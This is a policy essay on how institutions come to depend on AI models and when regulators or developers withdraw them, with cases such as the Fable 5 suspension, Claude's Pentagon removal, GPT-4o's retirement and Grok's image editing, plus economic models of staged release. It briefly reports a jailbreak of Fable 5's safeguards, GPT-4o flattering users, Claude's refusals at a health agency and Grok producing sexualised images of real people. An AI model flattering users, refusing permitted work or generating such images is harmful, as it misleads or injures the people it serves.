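If a tool is reliable and always available, the skill it replaces may not be worth preserving. Few people mind that clerks no longer do long division by hand. Unlike calculator makers, however, suppliers of AI assistants expect somebody to check the output. An employee told to verify every answer needs roughly the skill that the assistant lets her stop practising. That skill is therefore worth maintaining as a safeguard, even when the assistant does the job better on average.

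### What financial authorities know

Banks and insurers have to manage their reliance on outside suppliers more carefully than most companies do, because one failure can spread through the financial system. Financial authorities so have more practice in examining such reliance than almost any other regulator, but they have only begun to examine reliance on AI.

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and reported receiving 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one from an international organisation. Most authorities collected data on how widely firms used AI. Few tried to establish whether an AI service was critical, meaning that its failure could threaten a firm's survival, its most important operations or its ability to meet legal duties. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace the AI services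 they used. Most of the information came from surveys of financial firms. These surveys generally left out AI suppliers and relied on each firm's own view of what was critical.

Some of the best public data comes from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% two years earlier. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%, which is at least consistent with Arthur's account. Firms rated only 16% of the uses from outside suppliers as highly important.

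That last figure is reassuring if the firms understand their own operations. But Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that, among the same 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Such a firm may not know which of its processes would stop if the AI stopped working.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee took up the problem in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. It called for stress tests designed around AI, and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation lets regulators supervise a supplier directly. The Treasury had had the power to designate suppliers for more than a year but had not yet used it.

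In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation. She listed roundtables with firms, a joint group with industry, work on AI scenarios and a fourth survey due in 2026. She wrote that financial firms did not appear to use generative AI or AI agents in a way that endangered the whole system, though the risk could grow quickly. The letter provides good evidence that the Bank has been active, but no estimate of how long any firm would need to replace a major AI supplier, which is the figure that would answer the committee's worry.

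The first British designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. European regulators had designated 19 technology suppliers, including the first three, in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

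The British list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. This is sensible given current risks, because a cloud failure would stop far more of a bank's work than losing an AI assistant would. The gap is also smaller than it might seem, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to frontier models through their clouds. A bank that buys directly from a developer gets less protection. The Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

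Designating AI suppliers later runs into Collingridge's problem. The Treasury can designate a supplier only when its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. For a young AI company, evidence of such a threat appears once many firms already rely on it, and by then leaving the supplier is expensive.

International guidance is at a similar stage. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. One, as quoted in Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, addresses the risks of using outside suppliers, including concentration, supply chains and business continuity. The practices are not binding, and the board planned to publish the final version later that year.

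### What a dependence assessment records

The board's 2025 report also lists measurements that authorities could use, including the cost and time of switching between AI services. An individual institution can record much the same things. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the claims office, using invented figures.

| What to record | Question to answer | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
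| Uses | Which tasks rely on the system, and what stops if it does? | Summaries of 300 files a day; payments wait for them |
| Substitutes | What could do the work instead, and how well? | A rival assistant, untested on these files; handlers reading files themselves |
| Time to switch | How long until the work runs normally again? | 60 working days, mostly for testing and training |
| Shared suppliers | Which other systems fail at the same time? | The customer chatbot runs on the same model |
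| Tested fallback | When did staff last do the work without it, and what happened? | Never |

An inventory of contracts will not include AI features that arrived inside other software, so completing the entry for uses also requires asking staff what they do with those features.

The time needed to switch often matters more than the price of a licence. Suppose an office processes 300 files a day, and each takes a handler 20 minutes with the assistant and 32 without it. If the office loses the assistant, it needs 60 extra hours of work a day. That adds up to 600 hours if installing a replacement takes 10 working days, and 3,600 if it takes 60. Now suppose that after another year of relying on the assistant, the handlers are so out of practice that they need 40 minutes per file without it. The office would then need 6,000 extra hours over the same 60 days, although neither the contract nor the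 software has changed.

Shared suppliers are easy to overlook. A company may buy products from two different firms in case one fails, then later discover that both depend on the same model or cloud. Using more suppliers can reduce this risk, but the Financial Stability Board warns that too many can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

A fallback plan is of little use if staff haven't practised it. The office could have its handlers work without the assistant for one day every three months, count the files they finish and check a sample for mistakes. At the starting figures, this would take about 60 staff hours each time, and it would keep the handlers' skills in use. It would also prepare the office for a cutoff outside its control. MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reports that British MPs raised this possibility in July 2026, after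 American restrictions on advanced models.

An office can start most of these records after staff have used a system for a while, but it can't properly measure how long a file took without the assistant once the assistant has arrived. The Polish researchers could look for a loss of skill only because the centres had records of their detection rates from before AI.

A full assessment would be excessive for a tool that suggests meeting times. An institution can start with a rough question, such as what would go wrong if the tool suddenly became unavailable for a month, and assess further only if the answer is worrying.

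### The argument that deep adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would doubt that dependence forms as quickly as this section suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the last stage is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow the adoption of AI further in safety-critical work.

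They also warn against reading too much into user counts. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but by one estimate they cite, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Later figures show the same difference between wide use and deep use. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

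These numbers measure different things, so they can't meaningfully be subtracted from one another. ChatGPT's count covers people worldwide, many of whom use it at home. The Census figure counts a family bakery the same as a national supermarket chain, and a firm that drafted one email with AI the same as one that rebuilt its accounts department around it. McKinsey's figure covers only the largest companies and relies on their own description of themselves as "scaling". None of the three measures what would happen if the AI became unavailable.

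Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about the economy as a whole. A supplier can switch on a feature in a day and a user can form a habit in a few weeks, but redesigning work takes much longer, and most firms have probably not reached that stage. The financial authorities' finding that few critical operations rely on generative AI supports this view, though it rests on the limited monitoring that the same authorities describe.

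Low average use of AI can hide deep dependence in particular places. If AI assists with 3.5% of work hours and everyone uses it equally, each person with a 40-hour week gets help for 1.4 hours and could easily do without it. The average is the same if only one worker in 29 uses AI, but does so all day, and in that case some teams can no longer work without it. Dependence also doesn't require large benefits. A department that has dismantled its old procedure can be unable to give up the tool that replaced it, even if the tool saves nothing.

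One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Epic, which makes medical records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool when outside researchers tested it at one hospital system and reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly. But the hospitals had not been slow to adopt this tool, which came inside records software they already used.

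## Withdrawing a model after people depend on it

Before a model is released, an official who doubts its safety can wait for more tests without taking away anything people already have. After release, people keep using the model while the official waits. People who favour early checks argue that release also shifts the burden of proof to whoever would remove the model, gives users interests to defend, and means that removing the model does harm.

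Simple arithmetic shows what follows from the last claim. Suppose a model brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm H. An official who weighs only these would refuse its release if pH is greater than B. Once people depend on the model, removing it also costs them S, the loss from having to stop. The official would then withdraw it only if

pH > B + S.

With B = 10, H = 1,000 and S = 20, all in the same unit, the official would refuse to release a model if its risk were above 1%, but would withdraw it only if the risk were above 3%. The official could therefore reasonably refuse to release a model with a 2% risk, yet leave the same model in place if it were already on the market. The formula does not determine who has to show how large p is.

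### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity.

This time, evaluation came before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

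Within three days the government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, reported by researchers at Amazon, that got the model to help find software flaws. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, effective immediately, that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

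Executive Order 14409, then ten days old, had kept government review voluntary, but export-control law gave the Commerce Department a compulsory power anyway.

According to Anthropic, the directive cited national security but gave no details. The government's later public explanations were brief. There was still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who learned on a Friday that one safeguard had failed could not know how far the failure went.

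Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated one attack, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. The company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It did not object to the government having this power, and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

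Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right way to judge the added danger, because an attacker gains little from a trick that produces what other models provide freely. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in restoring the product. It also reported that government researchers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's evaluators had a better opinion of the suspended product than the directive implied.

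On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

The Commerce Department's letter, reported by 9to5Mac, says Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity in return for the department dropping the licence requirement. The company also offered government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes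 them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

There is little record of what customers lost. Vercel, which gives programmers access to many AI models, told its users it did not know whether Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and the public had had Fable 5 for only three days. In its statement, Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which must refer to the number who could use it, since hardly anyone can have come to rely on it by then. The defenders who used Mythos 5 may have lost more. Those in the United States went without it for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

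The withdrawal also damaged trust. Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that could vanish from the global market. This wariness is bad for Anthropic's sales, but it could also lead customers to arrange a fallback. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting everyone off.

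### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude began with a contract dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

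In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for such work. So the department reopened the question of how it could use Claude after its staff had worked with the model for a year or more.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the second treats the company as essential to national security.

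Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and wrote that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months "to allow for a seamless transition", as CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reported. Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it received official notice on 4 March and did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

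The six months are good evidence of reliance, because a government that calls a product a danger would normally remove it at once. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Claude was then the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that unnamed sources said the military was using it in the war on Iran. The memo, dated 6 March, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from systems including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. It allowed exemptions only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

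Defense officials admitted that disentangling Claude would be complex, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, and sources doubted that Grok was an equal substitute. Contractors also had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's products in their defense work. Franklin Turner, a lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, said most would find it very hard to be sure about their whole supply chain and expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

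The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Nine days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving classified work off Anthropic's products. By then it had set itself a deadline of 30 September. That autumn, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using the products.

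The department thus needed roughly seven months to replace a frontier model, and almost no other institution can supply such a figure. It is imprecise because a California court had suspended one version of the designation in March, which may have slowed the work, and because the department had to clear other models for classified use in the meantime. The department does not appear to have published the cost, the number of exemptions or any loss in performance. Hegseth issued his instruction to buy systems with replaceable parts in January, long after the department had started using Claude.

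Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. The statute before her concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. She issued a permanent injunction but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

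On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. Claude had refused some researchers' questions at a health agency, and officials feared that soldiers could die if it refused during an operation. But according to the California ruling, the refusals happened because the health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The majority also excused the department for skipping the required notice, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion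 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request appears to have still been pending at the start of December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

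Soldiers' dependence on Claude was also an argument for removing it, although dependence usually protects a product. A refusal by Claude could cost lives only if soldiers relied on it and had nothing else to use. The war also helped the government in court. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

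### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months. Users had an immediate replacement in GPT-5, which did better on most tests, but many of them objected. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o. Others missed its warmth or described losing it as losing a friend.

Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it had returned for all of them. He admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people depended on for their work, and he promised plenty of notice next time. No regulator or court took part. OpenAI restored the model because many of its users paid for monthly subscriptions they could cancel, and people with free accounts did not get it back.

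OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but OpenAI kept to the date.

The percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Given ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, one in a thousand could mean several hundred thousand people. The total also includes free users, who could no longer select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, the same people would make up 2% of those who could select it.

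OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice, which is not obviously "plenty of notice". It probably mattered more that subscribers had been able to use both models for about six months, during which most of them moved to the newer one. OpenAI also used that time to let people adjust the tone of its newer models, which dealt with one of the main complaints.

Keeping GPT-4o available also had drawbacks. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model flatter users, and the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents concerns the same model. Users' strong attachment to a chatbot is a good reason to warn them before withdrawing it, but it may also be a sign that the chatbot is harming some of them.

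### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly so, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

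X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. Reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still get some of these images. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

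Lock-in cannot explain why this took more than two weeks. Hardly anyone could claim to depend on the feature, so S was close to zero, and the harm was plain within days. The company kept the feature until several governments had acted, and nobody could recall the images already copied. A few hours of testing before launch would very likely have revealed the problem, because ordinary users found it without special skill.

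### Withdrawal compared with prior approval

| Case | Who decided | Notice | Fallback | Time to resolution | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | Older Claude models, rival models | 19 days | Both: Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth | Six months | Rival models, none yet on classified systems | About seven months, with litigation continuing | The product |
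| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5 | Under a week | The decision to remove it |
| GPT-4o, early 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer GPT-5 models | 15 days | The product |
| Grok's image editing, January 2026 | X, under pressure from governments | None | Hardly needed | About 16 days | The product, after the harm |

The claim about the burden of proof fits these cases least well. It does fit Grok, where most authorities acted only after the harm was visible to everyone. But the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without publishing any evidence, and Anthropic had to satisfy the department before the model could return. In the Pentagon case, one court examined the government's reasons closely and the other accepted a reasonable fear as enough. OpenAI owned GPT-4o, so it could withdraw the model without proving anything. Who carries the burden seems to depend mostly on the legal power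 being used, and national-security powers put much of it on the developer.

The events of June 2026 also allow a rough comparison between withdrawing a model and requiring approval before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that at about the time Washington suspended Fable 5, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This was a request, not a formal approval, but it came before wide release. Other customers had to wait for GPT-5.6, but no service that already relied on it stopped working.

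Delaying a release also harms people, but they rarely know what they are missing. A programmer who loses Fable 5 halfway through a project will complain, while one who gets GPT-5.6 two weeks late probably won't. Officials who judge by complaints will therefore overestimate the harm of withdrawal relative to delay.

Prior approval would not have removed the need to withdraw Fable 5. The US government helped test the model's safeguards before launch, but the weakness still came to light within days. If the government had formally approved the model, it might have been slower to act, because it would have had to admit its own mistake.

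A formal approval could also have helped by making the government say in advance which weaknesses it would not tolerate. On 9 June neither Anthropic nor its customers knew that a narrow jailbreak could lead to a recall. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A developer has an interest in low scores, so the scale would be more convincing if someone else applied it.

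For a customer like the Pentagon, the equivalent of prior approval is agreeing on permitted uses and exit terms before staff rely on the model. Amodei offered several times during the negotiations to help the department move to another supplier, but by then switching would take months.

Developers and their customers also have some control over how disruptive withdrawal is. Keeping both the old and new models available for a period lowers S, as does having a fallback that staff have already tried. If S were 2 instead of 20 in the earlier example, the official would withdraw the model at any risk above 1.2%, close to the 1% that would have stopped its release.

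## When early deployment is justified, and what staged access changes

Releasing a model early is less risky when the developer can easily withdraw it. The developer may also learn things from users that tests could not have shown. Much of the case for early deployment rests on these two points, and economists have worked out when they hold.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually stronger models, watches how people use each one and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if progress is continuous, the best preparation for the next model is experience with the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing models this way also gives people the benefits sooner and gives society time to adapt. If AI as capable as humans instead arrived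 in one sudden jump, developers could only rehearse for that moment, and it would make sense to treat weak models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2.

OpenAI's experience partly supports the argument for early deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access until it had built better safeguards. But the users were OpenAI staff working under monitoring, so the company found the failures without a public release.

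Other harms may appear only when many people use a model. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Laboratory tests of how well a model writes an essay can't show what happens to a school where every pupil has had the model for a year.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues more broadly for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies without first getting approval. According to *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, Thierer wants the government to handle AI by enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through tools such as voluntary standards. He takes this view because he worries that policies designed around the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones.

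There is some evidence that caution has this effect. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But delaying one frontier model does less harm than Thierer's argument suggests, because people can still use the previous model. If a company holds back a new model for a month, its customers lose a month of the improvement but keep the other benefits of AI.

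Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's account biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, and the record supports him, since the staged release of GPT-2 looks much like iterative deployment. OpenAI does say, however, that if a future model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might limit access to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed.

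### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They warn, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin adds in its summary that early action could inhibit innovation.

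This description has unusually broad backing. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. But the dilemma alone doesn't favour either side, because supporters of early release can cite the danger of acting on weak evidence and critics can cite the danger of waiting for strong evidence. The choice depends on which mistake would be harder to correct and whether the missing evidence would arrive during a delay.

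### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, formalized this problem for irreversible decisions, such as building in a wild valley. They showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own if the decision-maker will know more later. Comparing only average gains and losses leaves this value out.

Suppose that using a model early yields a benefit of 10. The model then has an 80% chance of proving safe, which adds 50, and a 20% chance of proving harmful, which causes an irreversible loss of 100.

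| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 | 30 |
| Wait for proof, then deploy only if safe | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy anyway | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 | 20 |

Waiting for proof gives up the benefit of 10 from early use but avoids an expected loss of 20. A six-month delay in which nobody tests the model gives up the same 10 without avoiding any of that loss, so it is the worst of these three choices.

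Now suppose that the developer can undo the harm at a cost of c. Deploying now is worth 10 + 40 − 0.2c, which is more than 40 whenever c is below 50. If withdrawing the model and compensating its users costs 20, deploying now is worth 46. But c can rise after release as users build their work around the model, perhaps from 20 in the first month to 80 after two years. Early deployment is therefore the better choice only if the developer discovers the harm quickly enough to undo it while c is still below 50.

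The case for delay depends just as much on the quality of the tests. Suppose again that the harm is irreversible, and that tests during the delay catch a share q of harmful models and never reject a safe one. Waiting is then worth 20 + 20q, which exceeds the 30 from deploying now only if the tests catch more than half of the harmful models. Harms that no test can reveal therefore weaken the case for delay.

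### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of eventually causing a disaster, which arrives at a rate of λ per year. The damage in each sector grows with the power of the technology. A sector using the technology when disaster strikes has a probability η of being unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which may not be able to stop pupils using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

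People learn from the passage of time alone. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none will come, however few sectors use the technology. A planner who counts all gains and losses switches a sector to the new technology when

the yearly gain from switching > μλη × the value lost if the sector gets stuck.

In the paper's main example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would get stuck with it. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

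A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little compared with the larger benefits still to come. Under the formula, adoption begins after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. But adoption of the faster technology soon falls behind, and more than 90% of sectors adopt it later than they would adopt the slower one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

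These decades are of little use in deciding how long to hold back a particular AI model. The timetable in the example is long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing at first, and partly because evidence arrives slowly. If a disaster took two years on average to arrive instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 11.5 years.

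Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage it could cause. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on the technology would slow every company down without correcting the order. They therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, which they compare to the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses.

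### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans accepts much of this reasoning but models learning differently. In his two-period model, a planner chooses the share of the economy, x, that adopts AI in the first period. Adoption brings a benefit b. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case adoption also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that a harm becomes apparent in the first period equals x, so if nobody uses AI, nobody learns whether it is harmful.

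When adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight given to the second period. The last part is the benefit of continuing if no harm has appeared. Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. With learning from use, the limit rises to 39%, because the planner can accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. (In the January 2024 draft, the formula for this limit has a sign wrong and would give 61%.)

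Putting the same figures into the rest of Gans's model gives the best share of first-period adoption under different assumptions:

| How people learn about harm | Reversible, 20% risk | Reversible, 27% risk | Irreversible, 20% risk | Irreversible, 27% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| From use | 100% | 100% | 69% | 45% |
| From tests that catch half of harms | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

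Learning from use makes a pessimistic planner more willing to adopt the technology. If adoption is irreversible, it also makes an optimistic planner more careful, because adoption in part of the economy can reveal the harm before the rest is stuck with it. But if tests can reveal the harm without any adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, both planners should wait when adoption is irreversible.

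The disagreement is mostly about facts. Acemoglu and Lensman justify their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that people may sometimes learn more from early use. Gans points out that governments already test drugs and buildings in advance, but that this works less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour.

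By this standard, faults that a short test would reveal, such as Grok generating images that undress people, are a poor reason to learn from public use. Chatbots' effect on pupils is a much better candidate for such learning, but schools may also find it hard to reverse. For that combination, Gans recommends partial adoption, based on his model. In his newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he therefore favours small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

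### A head start for defenders

Staged access is one way to run such an experiment, and its value depends on how many harmful models the trial reveals before wide release. In the earlier example, suppose the developer first gives the model to a tenth of its users. Early use then adds 1 instead of 10, and an irreversible harm subtracts 10 instead of 100. If the trial reveals every harmful model, the plan's value is 1 + 40 − 2 = 39, almost as high as waiting for proof. If it reveals only half of them, the value falls to 30, the same as releasing to everyone at once.

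In cybersecurity there is a second reason for stages, which is that the early users can repair things. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a developer that gives a new AI model to defenders first and to everyone, including attackers, after W rounds of a week each. The developer chooses W to maximise

U(W) = u(W) − c × W,

where u(W) is how well the defenders do and c is the weekly cost of keeping the model from the public. A longer head start protects the defenders more but costs the developer more.

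Defenders need the head start because their work takes longer. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimate each side's weekly chance of completing each step with Claude Opus 4.6 and with its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding up the average times, with a week for shipping, gives the following:

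| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a repair after | Attacker has a working attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

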